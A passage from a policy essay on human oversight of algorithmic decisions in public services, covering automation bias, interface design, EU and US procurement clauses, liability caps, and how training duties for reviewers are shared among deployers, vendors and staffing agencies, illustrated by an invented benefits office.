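In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argued, the policies give officials and the public a false sense of security, make flawed tools look acceptable, and let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the staff who use the tools.

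The laws on automated decisions strengthen his argument. An organisation falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules if its reviewers are competent and have real authority, even if they still follow most wrong outputs, as the radiologists did. The people affected then lose the protection of those rules and gain little from the review.

Green would require agencies to justify a tool before they use it. They would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the oversight they propose. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. He calls this institutional oversight, as opposed to relying on individuals to catch errors one at a time.

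Imperfect oversight can still prevent harm. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly flags 100 households a month and reviewers clear 45 of them. If the office would otherwise stop payments automatically, the reviewers have kept 45 households from losing money. Reviewers can also listen to a household's explanation and consider circumstances that the score leaves out. Oversight does not replace the developer's duty under the EU's AI Act to design out risks.

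Green would compare the office with one that never bought the tool. In that comparison, 55 families a month lose payments because of the tool's mistakes, and the office may have bought it only because having reviewers reassured everyone. The comparison also has to include the mistakes staff would make without the tool, which could be more or fewer than 55. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what agencies would do if the law did not count human review as a safeguard. Reviewers are worth having if agencies would automate anyway, but requiring them may do more harm than good if agencies would otherwise drop the tool.

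Both sides can agree that an organisation should test whether its reviewers catch errors, not assume that they do. Sánchez argues that oversight is more likely to be meaningful if someone measures it, and the benefits office could do so with the planted cases described earlier. Green's criticism still applies unless the office acts on bad results. If reviewers keep missing the tool's mistakes after better training and a better screen, the office should stop using it for those decisions. The AI Act does not require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

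### The part that belongs to the designer

A system's design can make it harder to reject an output than to accept it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of research on AI risks, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. They also corrected fewer if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

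At the benefits office, confirming a flag might take one click, while clearing it means opening a second screen, choosing a code and typing a reason. Even if a trainer spent a day telling reviewers to question flags, they would still find it easier to confirm each of the two hundred flags they see in a shift. The software company can fix this by making confirming and clearing take the same effort. It could also show the payslips beside the flag, so that the check takes seconds. The consultancy may be able to change some of these settings, but the team leader probably cannot.

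Adding explanations is a less dependable improvement. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A fluent explanation of why a household looks suspicious could make a wrong flag more convincing, so the developer should test explanations on real users before advertising them as an oversight feature.

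Warning lights need the same testing, because the absence of a warning can also influence people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. A green light on a wrong flag could likewise lead a reviewer to leave the payslips unopened. A developer that adds a warning light should therefore tell customers how often it stays green when the output is wrong.

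The developer can do much of this work once for all its customers. Where Article 14 of the AI Act lets the developer choose between building oversight measures into the product and leaving them to the deployer, the evidence favours building them in. A deployer cannot fix a badly designed screen with more training, but it can refuse to buy the product or ask for results from tests with people who do the same job as its staff.

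The deployer remains responsible for reviewers' experience, how many claims they handle and whether they keep practising without the tool, because no screen can provide these. The two organisations should run the planted-error test together on the finished screen. If most reviewers miss the same planted error, the software company should change the screen or fix the tool. If only two miss it, the deployer should train those two.

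## How do contracts divide training and supervision?

A developer and a deployer will rarely run a planted-error test together unless their contract requires it. The AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet binding, and the US training rule for federal agencies does not cover suppliers, so for now a supplier's obligations to its customer's staff depend mostly on the contracts it has signed.

The European Commission has written model clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the federal government's purchasing contracts, has issued a clause for contracts that involve large language models. Both require the supplier to make human oversight possible and to disclose what it knows about the system. Neither the Commission's clauses nor GSA's first draft requires the buyer to train anyone.

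### What the EU clauses require of the supplier

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that a public body attaches to its main contract and completes by filling in eight annexes. The Commission describes them as a work in progress that does not reflect its official position, and leaves buyers fully responsible for how they use them.

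Most of the clauses turn the developer's duties under the AI Act into promises to the buyer. A council that bought a system on these terms in 2026 can insist on risk management, full instructions for use and oversight features without waiting for the Act to require them. The parties can also apply the clauses to an algorithm that falls outside the Act's definition of AI, so they don't have to argue about whether a simple scoring formula counts as AI.

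Under the model clause, the supplier must give the public body adequate information and, "if applicable", train deployers. The clause leaves out the Act's instruction to consider how much the deployer is likely to know already, so a buyer has a weaker case for requesting a course. It also doesn't specify who should be trained. A supplier could train two managers at the benefits office, give the twenty reviewers only a manual, and plausibly claim to have met its obligation.

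This vagueness matters more because, unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier cannot charge extra for work that the template's clauses require. The supplier therefore has to provide any applicable training within the agreed price, which gives it a reason to decide that training is not applicable. A buyer can avoid a dispute over this by replacing "if applicable" with a description of the sessions, participants and content before companies bid, so that every bidder has to include the cost of the same training.

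The supplier must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the clauses repeat the five abilities in Article 14(4) of the Act. Like the Act, they refer to "either one or both" of two types of oversight measure, but they describe only what the supplier must arrange before delivery. They cover steps for the buyer's own staff, such as opening the payslips, only indirectly, by requiring the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures.

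A buyer can add specific measures in Annex F, but it is optional, and its template contains only a heading and a request to describe the measures. The benefits office could use it to require a screen that shows payslips beside each flag, or practice sessions on the tool's known errors. If the office leaves the annex out, it gets a general promise of effective oversight. In a dispute, it would have to show that a particular screen fell short of that promise, which is much harder than showing that a listed feature was missing.

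The most useful clause for the benefits office may be the one that requires the supplier to test the system before delivery, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. A test on last year's claims would have included the warehouse workers, so the office and the software company would have had a good chance of noticing the payday fault together. The clause covers whether the system meets the contract, not whether staff catch its errors, so the office would have to ask separately for its reviewers to take part in the test.

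### What the EU clauses ask of the buyer

The public buyer has few obligations. It must describe the intended purpose and give the supplier any non-confidential information the supplier requests and reasonably needs to manage risks. It must cover third-party claims over its own data. If it orders an audit, it pays the auditor, and it also pays the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit finds that the supplier has failed to perform. No clause obliges the buyer to appoint overseers, train them or give them enough time.

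This is reasonable, because the Commission wrote the template for buyers, and the AI Act will require the buyer to appoint trained overseers whatever it has promised the supplier. But the supplier's promise of effective oversight depends on the buyer's staffing. If a reviewer confirms 95 flags a day without reading the claims, the supplier can answer any complaint by saying that its screen worked and nobody read them. If the contract sets no caseload or level of training, the two sides will argue about what a competent reviewer should have done. Recording the buyer's duties in the contract would therefore help the buyer too, because it could answer the supplier's strongest defence by proving that it kept to the agreed caseload.

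The information clause would not solve the payday problem either, because it only requires the buyer to answer requests, and the software company would not know to ask about the warehouse. The office could instead write that many claimants are paid every four weeks in the description of the intended purpose, which covers the specific context and conditions of use. The software company's engineers would then have a good chance of recognising the problem.

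The clauses also contain *indemnities*, promises by one party to cover specified losses of another. The supplier must cover claims by third parties and supervisory authorities over intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights when the claims result from the buyer's use of the system. A wrong fraud flag does not necessarily infringe any of those rights, so the office could not count on the indemnity if a family claimed compensation for a stopped payment.

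However, a complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR that nobody had really reviewed a decision is a data protection claim. Read literally, the indemnity would make the supplier pay for that complaint even if the buyer's own caseload was the cause. The supplier's lawyers would probably ask to exclude breaches caused by the buyer's staffing, which would be reasonable because the supplier cannot hire more reviewers.

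The template sets no limit on the supplier's liability, but the main contract may well contain one. The template's strongest enforcement tool is the audit. Once a year, or after a substantial modification, the buyer may have someone inspect the supplier, interview its staff and report any defects. A supplier that does not correct them by the deadline is in default. The supplier must also document every risk it has identified and every test it has performed, and make these records available by delivery. The records should therefore include the payday fault, although a small office may need to pay an expert to find it.

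### The US clause from draft to final

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which implements an executive order against "woke AI" in government. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), vendors must tell agencies how they build, train and modify their language models. The firm calls the guidance the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, but relatively limited, since it bans no particular model. Knowing how a vendor built a model may help an instructor explain its mistakes, but the agency still has to turn that information into lessons for its staff.

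Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. That month, GSA released its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which required the contractor to "provide a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If the system worked in several steps, it had to summarise them, explain which model it had used and why, and link to its sources. Such a summary could help a benefits reviewer. If the tool showed that it had flagged a claim because of a second payment from the same employer in one month, a reviewer who knew that four-weekly pay sometimes arrives twice in a month would see the mistake at once.

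Under that draft, the government was responsible for oversight, and the contractor had no duty to train the officials who would carry it out. On request, the contractor had to supply only existing commercial documentation covering the system's known biases, limitations and performance, and anything else the agency needed for its impact assessment, so it did not have to write new material for the agency's staff. It did have to let officials report operational concerns without first classifying them as incidents. This helps supervision because a reviewer who notices a run of strange flags often cannot tell whether they amount to an incident.

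The draft's privacy rules would have made it harder for a contractor to train staff on an agency's real cases, which teach them the most. The contractor could have used government data only for performing the contract, for support and for purposes the contracting officer had approved in writing, and its employees could not have looked at the data unless strictly necessary. These protections for the public are reasonable, but an agency that wanted its contractor to build exercises from closed claims would have had to list this work in the contract.

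The March draft also made the *prime contractor*, the firm that signs the contract with the government, responsible for every "service provider" in its supply chain. These included companies that only licensed a model and had no contract with the government. If the benefits office were a federal agency and had bought its tool under the draft clause, the software company would have been responsible for the model firm's compliance.

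On 17 June 2026, GSA replaced this with a longer draft, published for comment in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes four roles in the new draft. A developer makes the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished application. At the benefits office these would be the model firm, whoever hosts the model, the consultancy and the software company. Each role had its own companion clause, which the prime contractor had to pass on. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), the human-oversight requirements stayed.

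Alston & Bird (2026) summarised GSA's public session on the June draft, where some speakers objected that summaries of a system's steps could give agencies a false sense of security and that access to the full reasoning would be better. They have a good case when an agency is investigating a failure, but a reviewer with two minutes per claim has no time to read the full reasoning. An agency could ask for both, and give the summary to the reviewer and the full reasoning to whoever audits the decisions. GSA officials acknowledged at the session that the hardest problem was deciding who is responsible for each obligation in a complex and fast-changing supply chain.

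GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause is a "class deviation", which means that GSA can use it as policy before formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it applies to new GSA solicitations and the resulting contracts, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

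| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which purchases | Any AI capability | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Human oversight | Contractor provides a means; government oversees | The requirements remain | Contractor provides "commercially reasonable" means |
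| Firms behind the prime contractor | Prime contractor answers for all of them | Prime contractor passes on a clause for each of four roles | Prime contractor remains responsible, uses best efforts to vet subcontractors, and passes terms on to those that handle government data |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Cap, plus notice and a chance to fix the problem | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

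FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports the 25% cap in the last row. The cap limits what a contractor pays towards the cost of taking the system out of service, but not what it owes when staff act on a wrong output. On a $200,000 order, the contractor would pay at most $50,000 towards removal.

The final clause requires the means of oversight to suit "the contracted use case". An agency that describes the use precisely in its order can therefore ask for more than an agency that just buys a chatbot. The contractor has to show a summary of the steps the system records, but does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

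The closest thing to a training duty is a requirement to provide guidance. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, lists guidance, documentation and technical capability among what a contractor must supply when compliance depends on how the agency sets up and uses the model. This probably covers instructions for switching on an audit trail, but it would be hard to read it as covering training for reviewers on which flags to distrust.

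The final clause also leaves out two situations where staff need supervision. The March draft covered all AI, but the final clause covers only language models, so it excludes a conventional scoring model that ranks claims by fraud risk. It also generally excludes AI that a contractor uses in its own systems and the government does not access. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause is about delivering AI models, not using AI. If an agency outsourced its claim reviews to a firm whose employees used the firm's own AI tool, the clause would not apply unless the contracting officer specified otherwise, even though the agency would find these reviewers harder to supervise than its own. The agency would have to put training and caseload terms into the service contract itself.

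### The usual commercial terms

Suppliers of ordinary business software usually make the customer responsible for checking the output. They also limit their *warranties* (promises about how well the product will work) and cap their liability, often at about one year's fees. GSA's clause takes precedence over conflicting terms, including those that users accept by clicking a button. Mondaq expects industry to keep objecting. A local benefits office has much less bargaining power than GSA, so it may be offered little more than the standard licence.

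Suppose the software company charges the invented benefits office €60,000 a year and caps its total liability at the same amount. The payday fault leads reviewers to wrongly stop 55 payments a month, or 660 a year. Each mistake costs the office €400 in staff time to reopen the claim, answer the appeal and send the arrears, for a yearly total of €264,000. The office could recover at most €60,000, less than a quarter of its loss. The total excludes the arrears, because the office owed that money anyway, and late-rent charges and other losses suffered by the families, because they have no contract with the software company.

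The vendor can argue that it needs a liability cap. If 200 offices use the same tool and the fault costs each of them €264,000, the total is €52.8 million, while the vendor's yearly income is €12 million. Software faults tend to hit every customer at once, so the vendor cannot count on income from unaffected customers to cover the losses of the others. Without a cap, it might have to raise its prices sharply or leave the market, and small offices would have fewer tools to choose from.

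Vendors also argue that they should be responsible only for what they control. *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from the government contractors' association CGP, made this argument about the June draft. Most contractors use or integrate a language model that somebody else owns. CGP pointed out that they generally cannot force the model's provider to disclose intermediate steps in the detail GSA wanted, or stop the provider's employees from reviewing content. The argument is also fair for reviewers' work, since a software company cannot see whether a reviewer opened the payslips.

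The case for a flat cap is less convincing for the system's known faults. The office cannot inspect the company's test records before it buys, and it may only learn about the payday fault after families have lost money. Under a flat cap, the company's maximum liability is the same whether it disclosed the fault or hid it. Legal 500 notes that even a contractor may depend on the model's provider for information about changes and incidents, and the final customer is one step further away. If the contractor does not have to answer for the provider, the customer has nobody to ask about those changes and incidents.

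Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, proposed a different principle in the debate over the GSA clause, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," according to FedScoop. GSA moved in that direction when it tied the passed-on terms to subcontractors that handle government data. This makes sense for privacy, because a firm that never receives the data cannot leak it. It would be a bad rule for training, because the company that made the model may know best where it fails even if it never sees a claim.

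FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports mixed but fairly warm reactions to the final version of the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called it a significant improvement with a stronger foundation for protecting government data. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation welcomed many of the changes but thought parts could still hamper technology companies that want to sell to government.

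A fairer licence for the benefits office would keep the liability cap for ordinary mistakes but lift it if the software company knew about a fault and left it out of the instructions. The company could then avoid unlimited liability by disclosing what it knows. It might respond by testing less, since it wouldn't have to disclose faults it hadn't found, so the licence would also need to list the tests it must run. The company might also disclose everything in one very long list, so the contract could require it to rank known errors by how often they occur and how much harm they do, and to give the reviewer a check to perform for each.

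### Dividing the work at the benefits office

The office needs terms in its contracts with the software company, the consultancy and the staffing agency. It has no contract with the model firm, so the software company would have to promise to obtain and pass on what the model firm knows. If the model firm refuses, the software company should at least have to tell the office and test for the likely failures itself.

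To protect the agency's reviewers from reprisal, the agency contract should also bar the office from replacing anyone for disagreeing with a flag. The office could still remove a reviewer who does badly on planted cases, since those results are evidence about the person's work.

Staff assessment is the hardest task to write into a contract, because either side may be at fault for a poor result. The parties can agree in advance that the software company must act if, for example, more than half of the reviewers miss the same planted error. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is easier to choose one before anybody knows who will have to pay.

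The consequences of a failure also have to fall on the party that caused it and help the families. A penalty paid by the software company does not restart a family's payments, so some of the remedies below restrict what the office may do with a flag. For example, claims beyond a reviewer's limit of 105 a day, calculated earlier, stay in payment until somebody has checked them. This rule costs the office money if it hires too few reviewers, which is a better incentive than a training certificate.

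| Task | Who does it | Evidence to deliver | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | The office for its twelve employees; the agency for its eight workers, using a syllabus the office approves | A dated record of what each reviewer has learned | The reviewer does not work with the tool; the agency supplies a trained replacement at its own cost |
| Knowledge of this system's limits | The software company, including what it obtains from the model firm; the consultancy for the score it set | Test results and a ranked list of known errors, with a check for each | The office withholds payment; the liability cap does not apply to a known fault left off the list |
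| Screen and records | The software company | Results of a trial with benefits reviewers; a log the team leader can read | The company corrects the screen without charge; the office may suspend the tool |
| Local procedure | The office, with advice from the consultancy | A short written procedure that includes the payslip check | The office bears the cost of the resulting mistakes |
| Practice with feedback | The office runs the sessions; the software company chooses which errors to include | Closed claims with known outcomes, and each reviewer's answers | Reviewers handle no live flags until they have practised |
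| Assessment | The office, at the pace of a normal working day | Share of wrong flags rejected and of correct flags upheld | The software company fixes errors that most reviewers miss; the office trains reviewers on the rest |
| Day-to-day supervision | The team leader | Monthly figures on caseload, overrides and audited decisions | Claims above 105 per reviewer per day stay in payment until someone checks them |
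| Retraining | The software company reports changes to the tool; the office teaches them | A written notice with new practice cases | The office stops acting on the affected flags until reviewers have practised |

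## Can a deployer hand its training duty to a vendor or contractor?

A deployer can buy training from its software supplier, a consultancy or a college. It can also pay another company to operate the AI system with that company's own staff. Neither contract normally transfers the deployer's legal responsibility for training. If the training is poor, the deployer may be able to recover money from the trainer, but it still has to answer to the regulator.

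A manager who signs a contract for "implementation, training and support" may easily assume that the supplier is now responsible for making sure staff are competent. In law, the deployer has usually bought only the services and still holds the training duty.

### Duties that an employer cannot give away

Lawyers call a duty *non-delegable* if its holder may hire someone else to do the work but stays responsible for whether they do it properly. Such duties are an exception in English law, where a business is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness.

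The UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. The council had hired an independent business, which supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The court held that the council was responsible for the care taken by anyone it hired to give the lesson, as well as by its own employees, and left a trial judge to decide whether the teacher and lifeguard had been careless. The judgment also quotes an 1881 ruling on indemnities, which said that a contractor's promise to cover the loss may let the hirer recover its money, but the hirer remains liable to the person who was hurt.

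An employer's duty to keep its workers safe is also non-delegable. In a 1930s coal mine case, as summarised by the UK Supreme Court, the judges said that an owner without technical knowledge must appoint someone who has it, and remains responsible however competent that person is. *McDermid v Nash Dredging and Reclamation Co Ltd* (1986) confirmed that an employer's reasonable belief in its delegate's competence is no defence. Similarly, under the European Union's (2008) general directive on safety at work, an employer that brings in competent outside services keeps its own responsibilities.

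This reasoning suits AI well. A small council may have nobody who understands a fraud model, so it would be careless not to bring in an expert, but it should stay responsible after hiring one. However, the rulings cover only some AI cases. The employer's duty protects a warehouse worker whom a badly supervised robot might hit, but not a household that loses a benefit payment because nobody taught the reviewer to open the payslips. The household would not easily fit *Woodland* either, since that ruling covers vulnerable people in the defendant's protective custody, such as school pupils.

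Another rule in the same judgment is a closer match. If a statute places a positive duty on an organisation itself, the organisation stays responsible when it entrusts the work to someone else. Articles 4 and 26 of the AI Act impose duties of this kind, because they name the deployer and contain no provision for passing the duty on. However, an English ruling does not decide what EU law means.

A bad course matters more under Article 26 than under Article 4. Article 4 now requires only measures that support learning, so a deployer that chose a suitable course with care has probably complied even if the teaching was poor. Article 26 will require overseers to have the necessary training. If the trainer skips half the syllabus, the overseers may not have that training, and the deployer would then be in breach whatever the trainer had promised.

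### The staffing agency and the host employer

Under US workplace safety rules, two organisations can share training. *Safety and Health Training*, a 2016 bulletin from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), covers workers whom a staffing agency sends to another company, the "host employer". The two are typically joint employers. The agency usually gives general safety training, and the host trains people on its own site and machines, because it controls the work and knows the hazards. They can write this division into their contract, but neither can avoid its ultimate responsibilities by requiring the other to perform them.

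The agency must therefore have a reasonable basis for believing that the host's training covers the hazards, and showing a video is not enough. If it has reason to doubt the host's training, it should work out adequate training with the host, provide the training itself or withdraw its workers. The host must train temporary workers as it trains everyone else, according to OSHA's general guidance.

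In one of the bulletin's invented scenarios, a construction firm asks an agency for unskilled labourers because they cost less than roofers, then puts three of them on a fire-damaged roof about 13 feet up. Nobody gives them fall protection or teaches them to use it. The agency gave them general training but never asked what the work would be. Both companies could face a citation, the construction firm because it ran the site and the agency because it made no effort to find out what the job involved.

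The other scenario is closer to office work with AI. An agency shows ten workers a video about machine guards and sends them to a factory with one of the agency's team leaders. The factory assumes they know its power presses and teaches them nothing. When a worker takes off a guard to clear a jam, the team leader reports it and the agency does nothing. OSHA concludes that the factory still had to provide the training on its presses, even though the agency had a team leader there. The agency should have checked that the workers understood the video, and had to act once it knew about the missing guard.

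The bulletin is advisory and concerns workers' safety, so it does not oblige an American agency to teach anybody about a fraud model. Its division of work is still worth copying, because each party teaches what it is in a position to know. When responsibility is shared, each side may wait for the other, so OSHA recommends that they agree who does each part of the training and tell each other when it is finished.

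### People who operate a system on someone else's behalf

Article 4 of the AI Act covers a deployer's own employees and outsiders who work with its AI systems on its behalf. In its questions and answers on AI literacy, the European Commission describes these outsiders as people broadly within the organisation's remit, such as a contractor, a service provider or a client. A service provider's workers need the right skills for the task, just as employees do. Whether the provider has to prove this under its contract depends on the type of system and the risk.

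According to Velasco and colleagues, the Commission updated its answers on 27 July 2026, the day the softer Article 4 took effect. Clemens quotes the updated version as still saying that contractors need appropriate skills. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur also includes contractors and service providers in its guidance on the amended article. Legislators eased the duty in 2026 but did not exempt outside staff.

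In 2025 the European Commission warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might in many cases be "ineffective and insufficient". That warning is less secure under the softer law, because an employer could argue that handing out the manual is a measure that supports learning. This would be a poor argument if the manual were full of technical terms, because Article 4 still requires the employer to consider what its staff already know. The Commission was firmer about high-risk systems, for which it said Article 26 makes further measures necessary. The 2026 law kept Article 26's training requirement, so this part of the warning should hold once the article applies.

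Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Resources in the EU* (2026) applies the rule to a company that hires an outside call centre, whose staff use the company's own AI tool to sort calls. The law firm says those staff must learn how to use the tool, what its risks are and how to reduce them, for example through human review.

Suppose a gas company hires a call centre to answer calls that an AI tool ranks by urgency. The tool might rank a caller who complains of a smell of rotten eggs below one who uses the word "leak". The call centre can arrange the training session and teach its staff to handle calls. But the gas company bought the tool, so it can ask the developer about such mistakes, and it decides whether a call handler may move someone to the front of the queue. If the gas company leaves all the training to the call centre, the handlers may never learn about the fault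 or whether they are allowed to correct it.

If the call centre brings its own tool, however, it would probably be the deployer, so the gas company might reduce its duties by outsourcing the software along with the staff. A regulator might not accept this if the gas company had chosen the tool, set its priorities and given the handlers their daily orders. The text of Article 4 does not settle the point.

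The Commission's mention of clients could mean that a software company must train its customers' staff. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* takes the possibility seriously. In Crowell & Moring's example of a customer that buys a CV-screening tool, the customer's staff are among the people who must understand it. On a broad reading, every developer would have an Article 4 duty towards every customer's employees.

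However, a customer that screens applicants for its own vacancies uses the tool on its own behalf, not the developer's. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act Update* (2025) offers a narrower reading that fits the text better, in which the duty sometimes extends to customers who interact with AI systems under the organisation's supervision. This might include a client's employee who logs in to a system that a service company runs. The benefits office is in charge of its own tool, so it should not expect Article 4 to make the software company train the office's staff.

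An employer that neglects contractors' training may not face enforcement until a regulator investigates it for something else. Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* reports that a commissioner from the Irish regulator expected authorities to treat an AI literacy failure mainly as an aggravating or mitigating factor in wider enforcement, rather than as a separate case.

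### What vendors and consultancies sell

The Bundesnetzagentur confirms that employers may use internal or external training, so buying a course is a legitimate way to meet Article 4. The simplest product is a short course with a certificate, although the training vendor Provimedia itself tells buyers that the law does not require a certificate. Much of the general material is free. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) advertises the German learning platform's free courses on the basics of AI and on the Act. Velasco and colleagues describe a UK scheme in which people earn a government-backed digital badge for completing short courses that are made by industry and assessed against a public benchmark.

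Large developers also run online academies that teach people to use their products. On bigger contracts, a developer or consultancy may place an engineer in the customer's offices for weeks or months to adapt the system. In a *train-the-trainer* scheme, the supplier teaches a few of the customer's employees, who then teach everybody else.

| What the supplier sells | What it can teach well | What the deployer has to add |
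|---|---|---|
| Online academy or certificate course | How AI systems work, their general risks and the basic use of a product | Its own cases, rules and known problems |
| Workshop on the tool | What the scores mean and which errors the developer has found | Which of those errors matter locally, and what staff should do about them |
| Embedded engineer | Errors that turn up in the customer's own records | Time with the operating staff, and someone who takes over when the engineer leaves |
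| Train-the-trainer scheme | Detailed knowledge of the tool, for a few employees | Paid time for them to teach, and fresh material when the tool changes |

An embedded engineer at the benefits office would have a fair chance of finding the payday fault, because the engineer would see the warehouse workers' claims as well as the code. But the engineer may deal mostly with managers and the IT department, and what the engineer learns will not reach the reviewers unless the office schedules time to share it. Staff can also come to rely on the engineer for answers, and they lose that help when the contract ends.

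Train-the-trainer schemes keep the teaching with people who know the local work and answer to the employer, but the training can lose content each time someone passes it on. An employee who spent two days with the supplier's engineers may give colleagues only an hour of slides. To prevent this, the supplier should hand over the practice cases and their answers along with the slides.

The deployer also needs to know what each person did in the training, which an attendance list would not show. Cirrus, the aircraft maker that contracted out its pilot training, had the right lesson in its syllabus, but the records did not show that the pilot had ever practised it.

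Cheap courses also take staff time, which is most of their expense. If all twenty reviewers at the benefits office take a 90-minute course, the office gives up 30 hours of work. Reviewing the forty planted claims described earlier, at four minutes each, would take each reviewer 160 minutes, or about 53 hours for all twenty. Practice on the office's own claims therefore takes less than twice as long as a general course, and it teaches reviewers about the tool they use.

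A trainer from the software company can show reviewers how to clear a flag, but only the office can tell them that they are allowed to do so and won't be marked down for it. Local procedure also has to come from the office. For example, whether to keep paying a family while its documents are in the post is a public policy decision, and a software trainer who answered that question would be making up the office's rules.

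### Should the seller teach the tool's limits?

The software company knows better than anyone where its tool fails, but it may lose business by explaining this well, because a deployer whose reviewers leave training distrusting the tool might not renew the licence. Velasco and colleagues observe that corporate AI training often prioritises productivity and using the tool, although staff also need to understand its limitations and failure modes. Boeing, which had a financial interest in short training, talked an airline out of extra simulator sessions for the 737 MAX. This one case does not show that software trainers generally hide faults, but their incentive is similar.

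A seller that worries about being sued is tempted to do the opposite and list every conceivable weakness, so that any mistake looks like the reviewer's fault for ignoring a warning. Reviewers learn little from this either, since they cannot be equally suspicious of everything while they clear a hundred claims a day.

There is still a good case for having the seller train the staff. It has the test results, it hears about failures from all its customers, and its engineers could explain in a morning what an outside trainer might need months with the tool to discover. A seller that wants to keep its customers also has a reason to prevent scandals, such as an office wrongly stopping hundreds of payments.

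Other trainers have their own interests. The consultancy at the benefits office chose the score above which the tool flags a claim, so if it taught staff about wrong flags, it would be assessing its own work. Course sellers gain if employers believe the law demands more than it does, and DLA Piper noted "overreaching claims in the market" about certificates and standard training. Law firms also have services to sell, and Crowell & Moring's alert on the literacy duty ends with an offer to develop training modules.

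Public bodies provide some trainers who have no product to sell. The Bundesnetzagentur points to a German network of around 100 AI instructors who support small and medium-sized businesses impartially. They could teach reviewers how to question a risk score, but they could not replace the software company because they would not have the test results for this tool.

The office can use the vendor's knowledge and still limit the conflict of interest by separating the teaching from the testing. The vendor supplies and explains real cases that its tool got wrong. An experienced reviewer teaches alongside the vendor's trainer and can ask what the errors would mean for local claimants. The office then tests the reviewers on some of its own closed claims, which the vendor has not seen. They will probably do badly if the training was a sales pitch.

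Before signing, a buyer can also ask the trainer for several mistakes the tool has made on real cases. A trainer who cannot provide any is offering a product demonstration rather than training.

### Following an agency reviewer through the chain

Suppose Ana, one of the eight agency workers, starts at the benefits office. The office has the Article 4 duty towards her because she uses the tool on its behalf. The agency pays her but does not use the tool itself, so it probably has no Article 4 duty for this work. If she were operating a power press in the United States, the agency would also have to ask about the work and check the training. In the EU, the office can require the same in the agency contract.

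Before Monday, the agency should find out what the tool does and how a wrong decision can affect a family. It gives Ana the general course that the office has approved and sends the office a record of it. If the agency forgets to train her, the office cannot satisfy a regulator by showing its contract with the agency. The office has to teach her the basics itself or keep her off the tool.

The software company's contract requires it to give the office the ranked list of known errors, with practice cases that include the extra payday, but the company does not need to meet Ana. The material should also be in words she can follow. OSHA requires safety training in a language and vocabulary that the worker understands, and that would be a good standard for software documents too. The consultancy explains to the office why it set the score where it did and which claims are likely to fall just above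 it.

On Monday, the team leader shows Ana the payslip check and gives her closed claims to practise on before she handles live flags. She gets the same training as the twelve employees, and the office confirms in writing that she may overrule the tool. That confirmation matters more for her than for the employees, because she is easier to replace and may be unsure whose instructions count.

Three weeks later, the agency's account manager calls to ask how the work is going. Ana says the team leader has given her 200 claims a day and told her to ignore payslips unless a claimant complains. The agency now has good reason to think her supervision is inadequate. Under the American approach to safety, it would have to raise this with the office and, if nothing changed, withdraw her or help fix the problem.

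The AI Act does not clearly require the agency to do any of this, and the agency has a commercial reason to keep quiet, because the office is its customer. The office should therefore name someone above the team leader whom agency workers and their employer can tell about such problems. It should also check Ana's figures itself, since 200 decisions a day would appear in the log whether or not she complained.

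If the office later pays the agency to run the whole review from the agency's own building, the agency will also take over Ana's day-to-day supervision. The office's Article 4 duty will continue because she will still be using its tool on its behalf, but its managers will no longer see how she works. They would need the agency's figures on caseload and overrides, and the right to put planted claims in the agency's queue.

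## Who pays when a member of staff acts on a wrong output?

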